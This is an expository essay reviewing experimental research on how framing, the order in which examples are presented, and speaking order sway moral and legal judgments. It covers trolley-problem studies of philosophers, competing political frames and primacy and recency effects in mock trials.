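Sparks and Ledgerwood studied gains in five experiments. They point out that almost all research on valence framing concerns possible losses, such as an epidemic or redundancies, where "positive" only means that the loss did not happen. A ten-cent charge for a shopping bag is a possible loss, while a ten-cent discount for bringing one is a possible gain. Either policy can be described positively (avoiding the charge, getting the discount) or negatively. When the scenario involved a loss, negative descriptions always had a more lasting effect. When it involved a gain, positive descriptions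 had a more lasting effect if the scenario was new to people, but not if it was familiar. One explanation is that creatures who looked out only for danger would never explore, so it helps to be alert to rewards in unfamiliar surroundings.

So the advantage depends on the subject of the dispute. In an argument about a threatened loss, the side that describes the other's option in terms of its victims has the advantage. In the case of the ten patients, the advocate for the drug can say that ten people will die if the money goes to screening, and the advocate for screening can say that forty will die if it goes to the drug. Both sides are likely to exploit this effect. The governor's case was one-sided because participants heard nothing about the challenger's record. A dispute over a single proposal is often one-sided in the same way, which gives the critic an advantage if the proposal is meant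 to prevent a loss. If the proposal promises an unfamiliar benefit, its supporters may have the advantage instead.

Renaming a proposal probably won't free it from a negative description. In two experiments, *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* found that the bias towards the negative description shrank when the second description was about a different object, but not when the same object had a new name. It found strong evidence that the bias is tied to a particular object and tentative evidence that it also spreads to other objects. An advocate could therefore try changing the substance of the proposal enough that it counts as a new one.

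An opponent can probably correct valence framing by telling the judge that the two descriptions are equivalent. If he only substitutes his own wording, he offsets the first description, but in disputes about losses this works less well when his wording is the positive one.

### When each side stresses a different consideration

Advocates in moral disputes mostly rely on emphasis. The drug's advocate talks about the promise to the ten patients, and the screening advocate talks about the number of people his programme would save. These are different considerations, so the screening advocate can't answer the first by rewording it as the second. He has to dispute the promise or persuade the judge that the numbers matter more.

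Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this kind of competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked adults and students about a plan to limit urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Beforehand, they had other people rate how effective the arguments seemed, and used the ratings to sort them into strong and weak frames. For the growth plan, the strong frames were preserving open space, in favor, and the economic costs, against. The weak frames were that the plan would build a sense of community and that ordinary voters don't know enough to decide the issue.

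Participants then read different combinations of frames. A strong frame with no opposition moved people's opinions. A weak one did little, even when people read it more than once. Two strong frames on opposite sides left opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved toward the strong frame's side, and in some comparisons the weak frame even seemed to reduce support for its own side. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it, and that the quality of a frame matters more than how often people hear it.

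Their design can distinguish offsetting from correction because some pairs of conditions keep the reply the same and change only the first frame. Among readers who saw the strong argument about economic costs, opinion ends up near the middle if the first side stressed open space, but moves against the plan if it stressed community. People's verdicts still depend on what the first side chose to emphasise, which is offsetting. An advocate who picks the wrong consideration can therefore lose an evenly balanced case, even if the judge could have thought of the better one herself.

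It is harder to say whether that loss is a mistake than it was with valence framing. A good reason should move a judge more than a poor one, so if strong frames are simply better reasons, Chong and Druckman have shown competition working as it should.

### What makes a frame strong?

In their review *Framing Theory* (2007), Chong and Druckman argue that a strong frame must appeal to a consideration people already have in memory, and that people must find this consideration relevant and compelling once it comes to mind. They warn against confusing strength with intellectual or moral merit. A strong frame can rest on exaggeration, a lie or a popular prejudice. It may also draw its force from a symbol or an endorsement and contain little information about the policy.

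Their measure of strength has the same limitation. People rate an argument as effective, and it then proves effective with similar people. Ratings gathered in advance can therefore forecast who will win, which is useful for predicting opinion, but they can't show whether the winner deserved to win.

Some of the ratings seem deserved. The argument that voters don't understand urban growth is a poor reason to oppose a particular plan, since it is mostly about who should decide rather than what to decide. Readers who gave it little weight were probably right. This suggests that people don't just follow the most familiar slogan, and that popularity and merit overlap somewhat.

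The overlap is probably worst where moral argument matters most. A consideration has to be familiar before it can be strong in Chong and Druckman's sense. Where most people approved of slavery, the average rater would have scored an appeal to property rights well and an appeal to the interests of the enslaved badly. An advocate for the enslaved could have replied to every speech and still lost, because the judges' ratings reflected the moral view in dispute. The weakness then favors whichever conclusion already has the familiar considerations on its side.

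Familiarity also affects which reasons a judge hears. An advocate who expects a sound but unfamiliar argument to fail to persuade has a motive to replace it with a popular one. If her opponent does the same, the judge will hear the two most popular considerations, and a close verdict may make it seem that both sides had a fair hearing.

A researcher could test how much a frame's strength depends on its merit by keeping the theme the same and changing the evidence. In the dispute about the rally, two groups might read frames that stress public safety, one reporting that the police recorded serious violence at the last three rallies and the other that a local resident feels uneasy. If the groups' ratings and opinions hardly differed, the frame's strength would come almost entirely from its theme. If the police records made the frame much stronger, we would have reason to think that better evidence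 helps a frame compete, at least when the evidence is easy to recognise.

### Delay and repetition

Courtroom speeches follow each other within hours, but in an election campaign the reply may come weeks after the first message. In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman argue that the success of a later frame depends on how firm an opinion the first one produced. People who formed only a loose impression tend to forget the first frame and follow the latest, while those who formed a firm opinion keep it and may argue against the reply. Repeating the first frame makes a firm opinion more likely.

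This fits the wider research on frames in sequence, which Boydstun and colleagues summarize as showing that people tend to respond to the latest frame unless someone has repeatedly stressed an earlier one. The 2007 finding that repetition matters less than quality is compatible with this, because that experiment presented the frames in a single sitting, where a weak argument stayed weak however many times people read it. Over a longer period, repetition can keep a strong argument from fading.

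An opponent benefits from replying quickly. A reply that arrives before the judge has settled on a view has to overcome only the first frame. After several repetitions of that frame, the reply also has to overcome the judge's attachment to her own opinion, and no wording may be able to do this. Formal debates avoid much of the problem by letting both sides speak within a short time, although the effect of speaking order is a separate matter.

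A prompt reply can even out the two advocates' influence, but it doesn't make the judge less sensitive to what they choose to stress. A judge whose loosely held opinion follows the latest frame can be swayed just as easily by the next one. If the judge's opinion resists the reply, it still carries the first speaker's influence.

### How large is the effect when frames compete?

Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing in their meta-analysis *Real, but Limited* (2022). Frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes overall, but only small effects when people saw competing frames. This is good evidence that the many experiments with a single, unanswered message overstate how much framing changes opinion when people hear opposing sides.

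A small average effect under competition is only limited evidence that an opponent protects the individual judge. If the two arguments win over equal numbers of people, the measured effect is zero, just as it would be if competition had made everybody ignore emphasis. We would expect a small average if well-matched frames offset each other, and Chong and Druckman's results for unequal frames suggest that such offsetting is what usually happens.

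The average also depends on which frames the researchers paired. If they choose arguments of similar strength to make the contest fair, the result comes out near zero. Advocates in real disputes may not be evenly matched, so an effect that is small in a balanced experiment could still be large when one side has the popular argument or the better speechwriter.

### Were these moral questions?

Few of these experiments were about moral questions. Of Druckman's four problems, only the disease problem is the kind of life-and-death choice that moral psychologists study; the others, on jobs, crime and investment, are policy or economic questions. Ledgerwood and Boydstun included a choice about lives lost and saved, but the experiment on the governor measured support for a candidate. Urban growth is a policy question. The rally comes closest to a moral dispute because it sets a right against a possible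 harm, although Chong and Druckman treated it as a policy issue too. Amsalem and Zoizner's experiments were about politics.

Framing may affect moral judgments less, because people who care deeply about an issue may be less open to framing, as Boydstun and colleagues suggest about voters, and many people care more about killing than about zoning. But opposing frames can offset each other only if the judge is willing to weigh one consideration against another. Someone who believes that a promise to a dying patient is absolutely binding will not move back towards the middle when she hears about the forty. If the drug's advocate is the one who tells her about the promise, the opponent's reply will not cancel the effect.

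An experiment using the case of the ten patients could settle some of this. Every judge would first read a plain list containing both the promise and the numbers, so that neither advocate could introduce anything new. The drug's advocate would then stress the promise to half of the judges and some weaker consideration to the rest, and the screening advocate would give all of them the same reply. Any difference between the two groups' judgments would come from emphasis that the reply had not undone.

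## Does the order of examples change verdicts, even among philosophers?

Advocates also argue by analogy. An anti-piracy advertisement once shown in cinemas told viewers that they wouldn't steal a car or a television, and then that downloading a pirated film is stealing. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) uses it to illustrate the common strategy of getting people to reach an easy verdict first, in the hope that they will carry it over to a case they are less sure about. The comparison may be a good reason, but if the judge would have reached a different verdict after hearing the same cases in another order, the order determined the outcome.

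Most experiments on the order of examples use versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, someone diverts the trolley from five people onto a sidetrack with one person on it. In *Push*, someone pushes a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In *Drop*, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. Each action kills one person and saves five, but most people object to *Push* much more than to *Switch*.

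One explanation is the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means to a good end than to cause it as a side effect. In Push and Drop, the victim's body stops the trolley, whereas in Switch, the five would be just as safe if the sidetrack were empty. Drop helps researchers separate this difference from physical contact, because the victim is used as a means but nobody touches him.

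### Two studies of professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers, other academics and people with no advanced degree, even though philosophers have argued about these cases for decades. In Schwitzgebel (2011), *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, 54% of philosophers rated a Switch-type case the same as a Push-type case when the Switch-type case came first, and 73% did when it came second. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. Results were similar for cases of moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and for pairs that contrast an act with an omission, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

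The two researchers then ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

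| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Order changed people's judgments of Switch far more than their judgments of Push. On average, people thought flipping the switch was mildly good if they read about it first and very slightly bad if they had just read about one of the other cases.

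The order also changed how many people treated the two acts as equivalent. When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Whether two acts are morally equivalent cannot depend on which one someone reads about first, so the inconsistency test applies. At least 21% of people would have answered differently about Push and Switch if they had read them in the other order.

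The study found no significant difference between philosophers and other academics in the size of these effects. Philosophy professors specialising in ethics went from 26% to 56%, counting Push and Drop together, while the remaining philosophers went from 42% to 52%. The difference between these two groups of philosophers was not significant, so we can't conclude that ethicists are easier to sway. The comparison included only 99 ethicists, which gives their 30-point shift a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

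The same participants also chose between a safe programme and a gamble in two problems, a version of the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown. In the problem they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble after reading about deaths, compared with 32% after reading about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

### Does it help to know better or to think longer?

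Before seeing any cases, half of the participants were asked to answer reflectively, by thinking of arguments for and against their first reaction and imagining what they would say if the case were changed or described differently. After each case, they saw a reminder and waited at least fifteen seconds before the question appeared.

People who were told to reflect took longer over the first trolley case, with a median time of 98 seconds rather than 49. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases alike (39% did, compared with 54% of those without the instructions). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order of the cases or the wording of the disaster problems affected them any less.

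Claims of expertise didn't predict steadier answers either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% considered themselves experts. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the other philosophers. The 13% who claimed expertise on framing effects were no steadier on the disaster problems. These subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the trends were mostly toward less steady answers.

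Druckman found that counter-framing, or showing people the options again in the opposite wording, mostly removed the effect of the first wording. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to imagine another description for themselves, it made no detectable difference, even though many of them knew exactly what the other description would be. The studies differ in other ways, and we don't know how many people followed the instruction. Still, an opponent who supplies the other description seems to help the judge in a way she can't be relied on to help herself.

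The disaster problems also included something close to a counter-frame. Each participant saw two problems, with different disasters and opposite wordings, and choices in the second were closer to an even split. This is some evidence against the view that the two wordings simply mean different things, because the second problem was worded the same wherever it appeared. The first wording still influenced answers about the second disaster and partly offset the effect of the second wording, so the more even split doesn't show that people were correcting for the framing.

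### Does order change people's principles too?

An advocate would gain more from changing the judge's principles than from changing her verdict on a single example, because the judge could then apply the new principle to the disputed case. The 2012 study suggested that the order of examples could change people's principles. After judging the cases, participants said whether using one person's death as a means to save several others was morally worse than causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw Switch first said it was worse, which endorses the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

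The order of the moral luck cases unexpectedly affected their answers as well. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of those with PhDs in ethics endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that favoured drawing distinctions, compared with 29% when both came in the other order. He suggests that skill in philosophy may show less in applying principles consistently than in finding principles to justify reactions the philosopher already has.

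The 2015 study failed to replicate the result. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a 3-point difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 effect. The confidence interval ran from 12 points in that direction to 6 points in the other, which excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012. Other academics were significantly more likely to endorse the doctrine when Push or Drop came first. The researchers had predicted the opposite and could not explain the result.

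The later study did differ from the earlier one. The disaster problems came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, the moral luck cases were dropped, and half of the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers saw Push under conditions close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. Their results were 55% and 54%, but with so few people the true difference could have been 20 points in either direction.

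The choice of examples, as opposed to their order, still had some influence on which principles people endorsed in 2015. Among the other academics, 60% of those who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop, although the doctrine treats Push and Drop the same. Those who saw Push may have felt a stronger difference between it and Switch because of the physical contact, then used the doctrine to explain that difference. There is good evidence that order changes verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it changes the principles people draw from them.

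### Why the influence runs mostly one way

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reviewed earlier experiments and noticed that a case people condemn tends to lower their opinion of a milder case that follows it, while seeing the milder case first does little to raise their opinion of the condemned one. In one of these experiments, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when that case came first and 78% when it followed the footbridge case, but acceptance of pushing the man stayed at 46% to 48% in both orders.

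Judging another case before Switch seems to lower ratings of Switch only if that case also involves trading one life for others. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested whether Push has this effect because it upsets people and the feeling lingers. They had some people read a disturbing story about incest or a neglected child before judging Switch. Neither story affected their ratings, although Push lowered them from 4.02 to 3.28 on a six-point scale of agreement. In another experiment, they changed Push so that killing the man saved nobody. This version ought to be at least as upsetting, but it didn't lower ratings of Switch.

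Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the one-way pattern by the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, diverting the train has two separate results: it saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the sidetrack. A reader can concentrate on either result, and most people who read Switch on its own concentrate on the rescue. In Push, the rescue happens only because the man dies, so a reader can't think through how the push saves people without thinking about his death. Reading Push first draws attention to the killing, which the reader can then concentrate on in Switch. Reading Switch first draws attention to the rescue, but in Push the reader can't consider the rescue separately from the killing.

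Their first experiment fits this account. Agreement with diverting the train averaged 4.40 when Switch came first and 3.51 when it followed Push (d ≈ 0.63). Agreement with pushing the man averaged 2.40 when Push came first and 2.45 when it came second. The pattern also appeared outside trolley cases, in stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes. In those stories, agreement in the cases with separate good and bad results fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they came second (d ≈ 0.38). Whether the two stories had the same setting made no significant difference, so people weren't just reacting to seeing a second trolley case.

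Wiegmann and Waldmann tried to rule out the possibility that answers to Switch might be easier to influence because people are less sure about it. They raised the number of people saved to 1,000, and ratings of Push rose to near the middle of the scale while ratings of Switch moved towards the top. Push should then have been the easier case to influence, but the order of the examples still changed only the ratings of Switch.

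But the causal account is incomplete. In the 2015 study, participants rated Drop less bad when it followed Switch (d = 0.31), and ratings of Push shifted a little in the same direction. Both cases have a structure that is supposed to prevent this. Wiegmann and Waldmann's first experiment had only about 86 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on Push. The account explains why verdicts on Switch change most, but it is too strict in predicting that verdicts on the other cases won't change.

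Order also affects a case that philosophers use as evidence. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Loop* case, the sidetrack curves back towards the five, and the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body didn't stop it. His death is a means of saving them, as in Push, but the act is flipping a switch. Anyone who thinks this is permissible has a reason to doubt the doctrine of double effect. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people's intuitions about Loop depend on context; according to *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects*, people found acting in Loop less permissible after Push than after Switch. Liao and colleagues conclude that intuitions about Loop lose their supposed value as evidence. At the least, philosophers who appeal to Loop should check which case their readers have just considered.

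### How an advocate could choose the sequence

In the case of the ten patients, the drug's advocate might open with a surgeon who kills a healthy person and uses his organs to save several others. Nearly every judge will condemn the surgeon. The advocate could then describe the screening programme as another plan to sacrifice a few people to save more. Wiegmann and Okan found that a similar case, with three patients saved, significantly lowered agreement with flipping the switch, though less than Push did. People only had to read about the surgeon, not give a verdict on him, so the advocate wouldn't need to ask the judge a question that might make her suspicious.

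The screening advocate would look for an easy case on his own side. Suppose one train threatens one person, another threatens three, and there is time to divert only one of them. Almost everyone would save the three. But in Wiegmann and Okan's experiment with 63 students in three groups, reading this case before Switch didn't raise agreement with flipping the switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann had slightly more success with a case in which someone pushes three people off the track, and the train goes on to kill another person further along. Agreement with flipping the switch rose from 4.28 to 4.69, but the increase was significant only on a test that assumed in advance which way the effect would go. Most people already approve of flipping it, so there may be little room for agreement to rise.

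This looks like a built-in advantage for the side that opposes a sacrifice. Both advocates can choose an analogy, but people's verdict on a first example seems to carry over more when they condemn it than when they approve of it. It is uncertain how far this applies to the ten patients, because ending a treatment is different from diverting a train, and the experiments didn't test health budgets or arguments between two advocates.

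An advocate might be more persuasive by moving between cases in small steps. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel gave fifty people five cases, arranged so that each differed only slightly from its neighbours. Push was at one end, Switch was at the other, and a trapdoor case and two cases about other trains were in between. Half of the participants started with Push and half with Switch.

Average agreement with flipping the switch was 4.08 on the six-point scale for those who started with it and 2.68 for those who reached it last. The share who disagreed rose from 32% to 68%, reversing the majority verdict. The effect size (d) is about 0.95, compared with 0.63 in Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiment with only two cases. Agreement with Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. With only 25 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the study did not directly compare small steps with a single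 large one. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three later agreed with Switch, while 11 of the 17 who began by agreeing with Switch later disagreed with Push.

A judge who hears a series of examples, each only slightly different from the last, should be wary if the series started with an easy one. The starting point can determine her final verdict even if every step looks reasonable.

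### Are people learning from the first case?

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have argued that some of these shifts may be legitimate. Schwitzgebel sets out their objections in a reply on his blog. Horne and Livengood distinguish "updating effects", which appear when researchers ask for a verdict after each case, from "genuine ordering effects", which remain after people have seen every case. Someone who judges Switch after reading Push may have learned something from Push, perhaps that saving the greater number doesn't justify every way of doing it. People who judge Switch first don't have that information, so if their verdicts differ, neither group need have made a mistake.

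Schwitzgebel concedes that most studies of newcomers can't exclude learning. He thinks learning is an unlikely explanation for experts, because a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years can hardly learn anything about it from one more paragraph. The 2015 results support him, since philosophers who already knew the cases showed order effects as large as the rest. He also points out that the question about the doctrine of double effect came after all the cases, so it measures an order effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. The 2012 result on that question did meet their definition, but it failed to replicate.

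Most of the experiments are weaker evidence about debates because they measured verdicts along the way, whereas a debate judge gives her verdict after hearing every example from both sides. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's computer program did not let people go back and change a rating. If those who started with Switch could have revised their answers after reading Push, the two groups might have ended up closer together. A better test for debates would give everybody the same cases in different orders and ask for all the verdicts afterwards.

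Horne and Livengood also note that perception shows order effects, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that a few order effects wouldn't discredit a whole source of evidence, but thinks it matters how large and how common they are. He and Cushman had found shifts of about 10 to 20 percentage points in every type of case they tried. Order is sometimes informative, since a smile that turns into a frown means something different from the reverse, but it is hard to see what an expert could learn from the order of two trolley cases.

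Finally, they doubt that reading two dilemmas has a lasting effect on what a philosopher believes, and infer that the effect probably doesn't matter outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel shares the doubt but rejects the inference, because an opinion that shifts one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday is still unstable. A brief effect is even more worrying in a debate, where it only has to last until the judge decides.

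One of his readers objected that philosophers hardly ever consider several cases in quick succession without a guiding question. Debates are closer to the experiments in that an advocate may well present several analogies within a few minutes. But the advocate will also say what they are meant to prove, which gives the judge a claim to question.

### Do these studies really test expertise?

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases often answer this research with the *expertise defence*, which holds that results from ordinary people don't carry over to professionals, whose training makes their intuitions more reliable. Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the early experiments failed to test this defence properly, though she doesn't claim that the defence is right.

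Her main objection is that ordinary participants have to work out what they think about Push, while philosophers have probably thought about it many times and could repeat their old answers. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, she imagines someone asking Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to relieve global poverty. It would be very strange if Singer had to work out his answer, since he has been writing about the question for over forty years. The order of two familiar cases shouldn't change what philosophers remember saying about them, so if it does change their answers, the effect needs explaining.

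Rini considers several explanations and thinks two are the most likely. Some philosophers may never have formed an opinion about the cases, and others may know that their reactions vary. Neither group would threaten philosophy as long as its members didn't build theories on those reactions. She distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them, since a philosopher could learn to discard shaky intuitions and still have as many of them as anyone else.

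Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman designed the 2015 study partly to meet this objection, and that order swayed participants who reported stable opinions as much as it swayed the others. Rini answers that "stable" is unclear in a questionnaire, and that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable. She would rather test philosophers on the particular intuitions they use in their work and consider reliable. That would be a fairer test of the expertise defence. But the existing results still suggest that asking people how stable their opinions are is a poor way to choose judges who will resist order effects.

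Rini also stresses that most philosophers may have been unaffected. By her reading, only 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists showed the order effect on the doctrine of double effect in 2012. But those figures are differences between groups, so they give only the minimum share affected.

Her other target was Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), who asked whether it matters if people imagine themselves or somebody else as the one who must act. Philosophers' approval was 25 to 27 percentage points higher when they imagined acting themselves, whereas laypeople were more willing to approve when they imagined someone else acting.

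Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, who describe the debate in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared ethicists with laypeople on several effects and failed to replicate that result. The wording of the disease problem swayed the ethicists, as it had swayed the philosophers in the 2015 study. But the focus of the question, which affected the laypeople, made no detectable difference to the ethicists. Training may therefore help with some kinds of presentation and not others. The two studies by Schwitzgebel and Cushman remain the main evidence that training doesn't help with order, and Schwitzgebel says results from other laboratories are needed before anyone can be confident.

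Comparing professionals with laypeople can't show what training does, because people who choose philosophy may have unusual intuitions before they begin training. Researchers in Warsaw avoided this problem by asking 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science about the same ten famous thought experiments seven times over three and a half years, beginning at the start of the degree.

The philosophy students changed their answers most clearly on two puzzles about knowledge, just after a first-semester course that covered both. Their answers about whether you must stay connected to a violinist who needs your body to survive shifted during the year they studied ethics, then shifted back. Training appeared to change opinions about individual cases, with no sign of a general skill that improved judgment across philosophy or even across one part of it. The study did not vary the order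 of the cases, so it did not directly test order effects. But if philosophers mostly learn what to think about particular examples, an advocate could get around their training by inventing a new example.

### Can the opponent reverse the sequence?

Suppose the drug's advocate has led the judge from the surgeon to the screening programme, and the screening advocate responds by going through the examples in the opposite order. The judge has already thought about the surgeon, so she can't hear his order as someone new to the examples would. The evidence suggests that he will often be too late. In the five-case experiment, most people who began by rejecting Push also rejected every later case, including the one that people usually accept.

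Speaking second may be less of a disadvantage for the drug's advocate. If her opponent has opened with an easy rescue, she can bring up the surgeon afterwards and ask the judge to reconsider the screening programme. Push lowers ratings of Switch when Switch comes next, so it may well also lower them when a judge returns to Switch after hearing Push. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't ask people to reconsider an earlier case. If it is right, reversing the order would not reliably offset the effect, since one side's example would influence the judge in either position.

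The screening advocate could ask the judge to compare the cases side by side. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* resolved more of their inconsistencies when they saw both cases on one screen. But a judge can become consistent by either condemning both acts or accepting both. Barak-Corren (2016) observed that psychologists knew surprisingly little about how people settle such conflicts when they have to consider both cases. If most people settle them by condemning the milder act, the comparison would help the drug's advocate.

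His best reply is probably to attack the analogy. The surgeon needs the healthy person's organs, so the death is his means of saving the others. In the screening programme, the ten patients' deaths aren't a means of helping the forty, who would benefit just as much if somebody else paid for the drug. A judge who sees this has a reason to treat the cases differently, and the reason is equally good whichever case she heard first.

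Explaining the difference between a means and a side effect would correct the order effect if it worked, but there is less evidence for this than for correcting a slanted description. Most of the philosophers in the 2015 study already knew the difference, and the order of the cases still affected their verdicts. For the opponent's explanation to work, the judge would have to gain more from hearing the distinction applied to the case in front of her than the philosophers gained from knowing it.

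## Does it help to speak first or last?

*Primacy* is the greater influence of what a judge hears first, and *recency* is the greater influence of what she hears last. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution begins the closing arguments, the defence answers, and the prosecution then replies, whereas German law gives the defendant the last word.

Psychologists first thought the opening speaker had the advantage. In 1925, Frederick Lund had students read arguments on both sides of questions such as protective tariffs and monogamous marriage, and found that the side they read first moved their opinions more. He called this the "law of primacy in persuasion". Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale took up the question in a 1957 book. Lawson (1968) explains in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* that experiments after Lund's showed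 that primacy occurs only under certain conditions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found an advantage for the first side, others found one for the last, and some found neither.

### How delays change who gains

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could explain some of the disagreement. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that each side's material formed a single block. People received the second block either right after the first or a week later, and gave their opinion either right after the second block or a week after it.

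Miller and Campbell reasoned that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. A fresh speech therefore has a large advantage over a week-old one, but it loses most of that advantage over the next week. To explain primacy as well, we have to assume that the first speech leaves a slightly stronger lasting impression.

Suppose the drug's advocate speaks first and the screening advocate second. The first speech has a lasting influence of 12 points and the second has 10. Each speech also has a temporary influence of 10 points immediately afterwards, 8 once another speech has followed, 2 after a week and none after two weeks. These invented numbers give the following results for the four conditions.

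| Timing | Drug (first) | Screening (second) | Miller and Campbell's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speeches, then an immediate verdict | 12 + 8 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | No clear order effect |
| Both speeches, a week's wait, verdict | 12 + 2 = 14 | 10 + 2 = 12 | Primacy |
| First speech, a week's wait, second speech, immediate verdict | 12 + 2 = 14 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Recency |
| First speech, a week's wait, second speech, another week's wait, verdict | 12 + 0 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 | No clear order effect |

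Most formal debates resemble the first row, where neither side should gain, but later experiments cast doubt on that prediction. *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (Mitchell, 2000) describes two experiments from the late 1960s in which people read prosecution and defence arguments of equal length and strength. In one, the net effect favoured the second argument ten times out of ten. The other found a recency effect even with no delay between the arguments or before the verdict.

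### Why judging step by step favours the last speaker

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an explanation in 1992 that doesn't depend on forgetting. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a judge adjusts her opinion for each new piece of evidence and starts from the adjusted opinion when the next piece arrives. For evidence that counts for or against a claim, the rule is

new belief = old belief + w × s

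Belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The strength of the evidence, s, runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the evidence counts against the claim. The weight w is α × (old belief) for negative evidence and β × (1 − old belief) for positive evidence, where α and β are the judge's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The stronger her belief, the more a negative argument lowers it and the less a positive one raises it.

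Take a judge who starts at 0.5 on the claim that the money should go to the drug. Let α and β both equal 1, and let each advocate's speech have a strength of 0.4 for its own side. If the drug's advocate speaks first, the judge's belief changes like this:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70, then 0.70 − (0.70 × 0.4) = 0.42

If the screening advocate speaks first, it changes like this:

0.5 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30, then 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.4) = 0.58

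The last speaker wins both times. The first speech pushes the judge's belief away from the middle, which gives the reply more room to move it back. The gap of 0.16 between the two results is the product of the two strengths, 0.4 × 0.4, and would be the same whatever the judge believed at the start. Two strong speeches should therefore produce more recency than two weak ones. Two speeches on the same side should produce no order effect. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) also lists this last prediction.

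A judge who followed Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, would reach the same conclusion whichever side spoke first. A speech that raised her probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would multiply her odds by 7/3, and an equally strong reply would multiply them by 3/7 and bring her back to 0.5. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports an experiment in which people gave more weight to the later evidence when the evidence conflicted. This recency effect was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

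The judge could also wait until the end and weigh everything together. In the example, the two speeches would then cancel and leave her at 0.5. But Hogarth and Einhorn expected people told to wait to adjust their opinions before the end anyway if the material was long or complicated, because it is hard to keep everything in mind. Mitchell suspects real jurors do the same, whatever their instructions, because they have to make sense of the evidence as it arrives.

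Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with 159 people and a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. The prosecution and the defence each had four pieces of evidence. People who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Order made no significant difference among people who gave a judgment only after each side's complete set.

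In their second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. This difference could be due to chance, but its margin of error is about ten points, so the last side might still have had an advantage of up to 15 points. The two experiments suggest that a judge should hear a whole speech before forming a view of it, but they don't show that doing so fully removes the effect of order.

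### What happened in mock trials

In an influential 1972 trial experiment, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli varied which side presented its evidence first and whether each side's evidence ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. The side that went last had a significant advantage in three of the four conditions, according to *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017). Reviewing Thibaut and Walker's later book, Diamond and Zeisel (*Book Review*) admired the group's careful controls but thought that comparisons between college students in a laboratory and real courts were often strained.

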